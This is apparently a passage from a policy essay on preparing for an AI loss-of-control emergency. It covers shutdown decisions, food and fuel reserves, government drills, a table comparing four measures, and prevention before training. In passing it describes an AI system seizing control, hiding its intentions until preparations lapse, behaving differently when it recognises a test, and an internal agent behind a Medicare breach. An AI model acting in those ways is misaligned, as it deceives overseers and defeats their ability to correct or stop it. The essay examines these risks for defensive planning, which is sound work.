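Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know that people can survive it. The arithmetic supports this for long shutdowns, where reserves cut the probability needed to justify the order by more than two-thirds, but reserves make little difference for short ones. A shutdown may have to be long, because restoring everything before the danger is over would mean starting the shutdown again.

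The same calculation shows a drawback of being prepared. If leaders order a blackout whenever the chance of a real emergency reaches 16%, up to five in six of their orders could be false alarms. After one mistaken two-week blackout, few governments would dare to order another, and the public might not cooperate if they did.

Food is probably the easiest reserve to start with. Gruetzemacher notes that researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but governments have not acted on the results. If two weeks of basic food and water cost $50 per person, supplying every American would cost about $17 billion. In the invented example, good reserves save 180,000 lives in a two-week shutdown. If food and water accounted for half of those lives, the purchase would break even at about a 1-in-50 chance of such a shutdown, from any cause, before the supplies expired. Medicines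 are harder to stockpile because many prescriptions last only 30 days, and someone near the end of a packet has almost nothing left. Electricity is the hardest to store, so hospitals and water plants need fuel for their generators and staff who can work without computers.

Gruetzemacher also hopes that visible preparations would deter an AI system from trying to take control. This is speculative. A system that expected people to be ready might instead hide its intentions for longer, or act before the preparations were complete.

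### Exercises

Governments have begun to rehearse decisions about AI, mostly in tabletop exercises. In June 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA held the first federal exercise on AI security incidents, with more than 50 experts from government and industry. After a second exercise that September, it published a playbook in January 2025 for voluntarily sharing information about such incidents.

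RAND has run a series of "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants play senior American officials meeting to recommend a response to a sudden AI crisis. These exercises can show whether leaders understand their choices and what information they lack. But participants are given the scenario at the start, so the exercises don't test whether an agency would learn of a crisis in the first place, for example by reading its email. In the Medicare case, the people in charge had no such description of events for three months.

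A more useful drill would start with lower-level staff. An AI company could send a realistic, unannounced notification at night, and a government could measure how long it took to reach someone with authority to act. Another drill could ask a ministry to work for a day without its AI systems. Both would cost little and would give officials a number they could try to improve, as New York's hospitals could after unannounced visits by actors pretending to have measles symptoms. Because these drills mainly test people, it matters less that AI models may behave differently when they recognize a test.

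### The four measures against the seven questions

| Question | Incident reporting | Emergency powers | Exercises | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do planners know enough? | Yes, incidents have happened | Only partly, since no trigger exists | Yes, and they can revise them | Yes for a few weeks, less for longer |
| Will it suit the future threat? | If developers can detect it | If leaders act early enough | If organizers update the scenarios | Yes, for shortages from any cause |
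| Has it worked in use? | Slowly, in Australia | For stock markets, not on this scale | In hospitals, at finding faults | Yes, Swiss stocks in shortages |
| Will funding last? | Probably, under a legal duty | It needs little | It is easy to cut | Only with rotation or a lasting duty |
| Who maintains it? | A staffed contact point | Lawyers and officials | Whoever must repeat them | Firms and households |
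| Will people use it? | Companies may delay | Leaders may hesitate | Senior people may not attend | Yes, if supplies are nearby |
| Can a rival cancel it or feel threatened? | Hardly | Foreign data centers are out of reach | Hardly | Hardly |

Reserves do best because they work even if no one knows what caused the emergency. They would be worth having even if no AI system ever escaped control, since storms, cyberattacks and ordinary blackouts also interrupt supplies. Reporting and exercises would also be useful, because they expose security flaws and slow communication. After the Medicare breach, Australia ordered its departments to review outdated computer systems (*Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, 2026). Special powers to shut down AI systems have the least everyday value and the greatest potential for abuse, but they cost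 little and are difficult to improvise during an emergency.

### Where only prevention protects

All four measures assume that people can still regain control. Gruetzemacher accepts that no response plan can help where this is impossible, and proposes reducing the number of such cases in advance, for example by requiring that people always be physically able to turn off power stations. Such a rule would help only if it covered most countries and if people stayed independent of AI in other ways. A government that can't pay pensions, run hospitals or command its army without an AI system may not dare to turn off the power, even if it can.

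Protection against a system that could defeat any attempt to stop it has to come before anyone builds it or gives it access to the outside world. The Medicare agent was an unreleased internal model, so checks at release would have come too late. Before training makes a system more capable, its developer would need to show that it can monitor and stop the system, and someone outside the company would need the authority to refuse permission.
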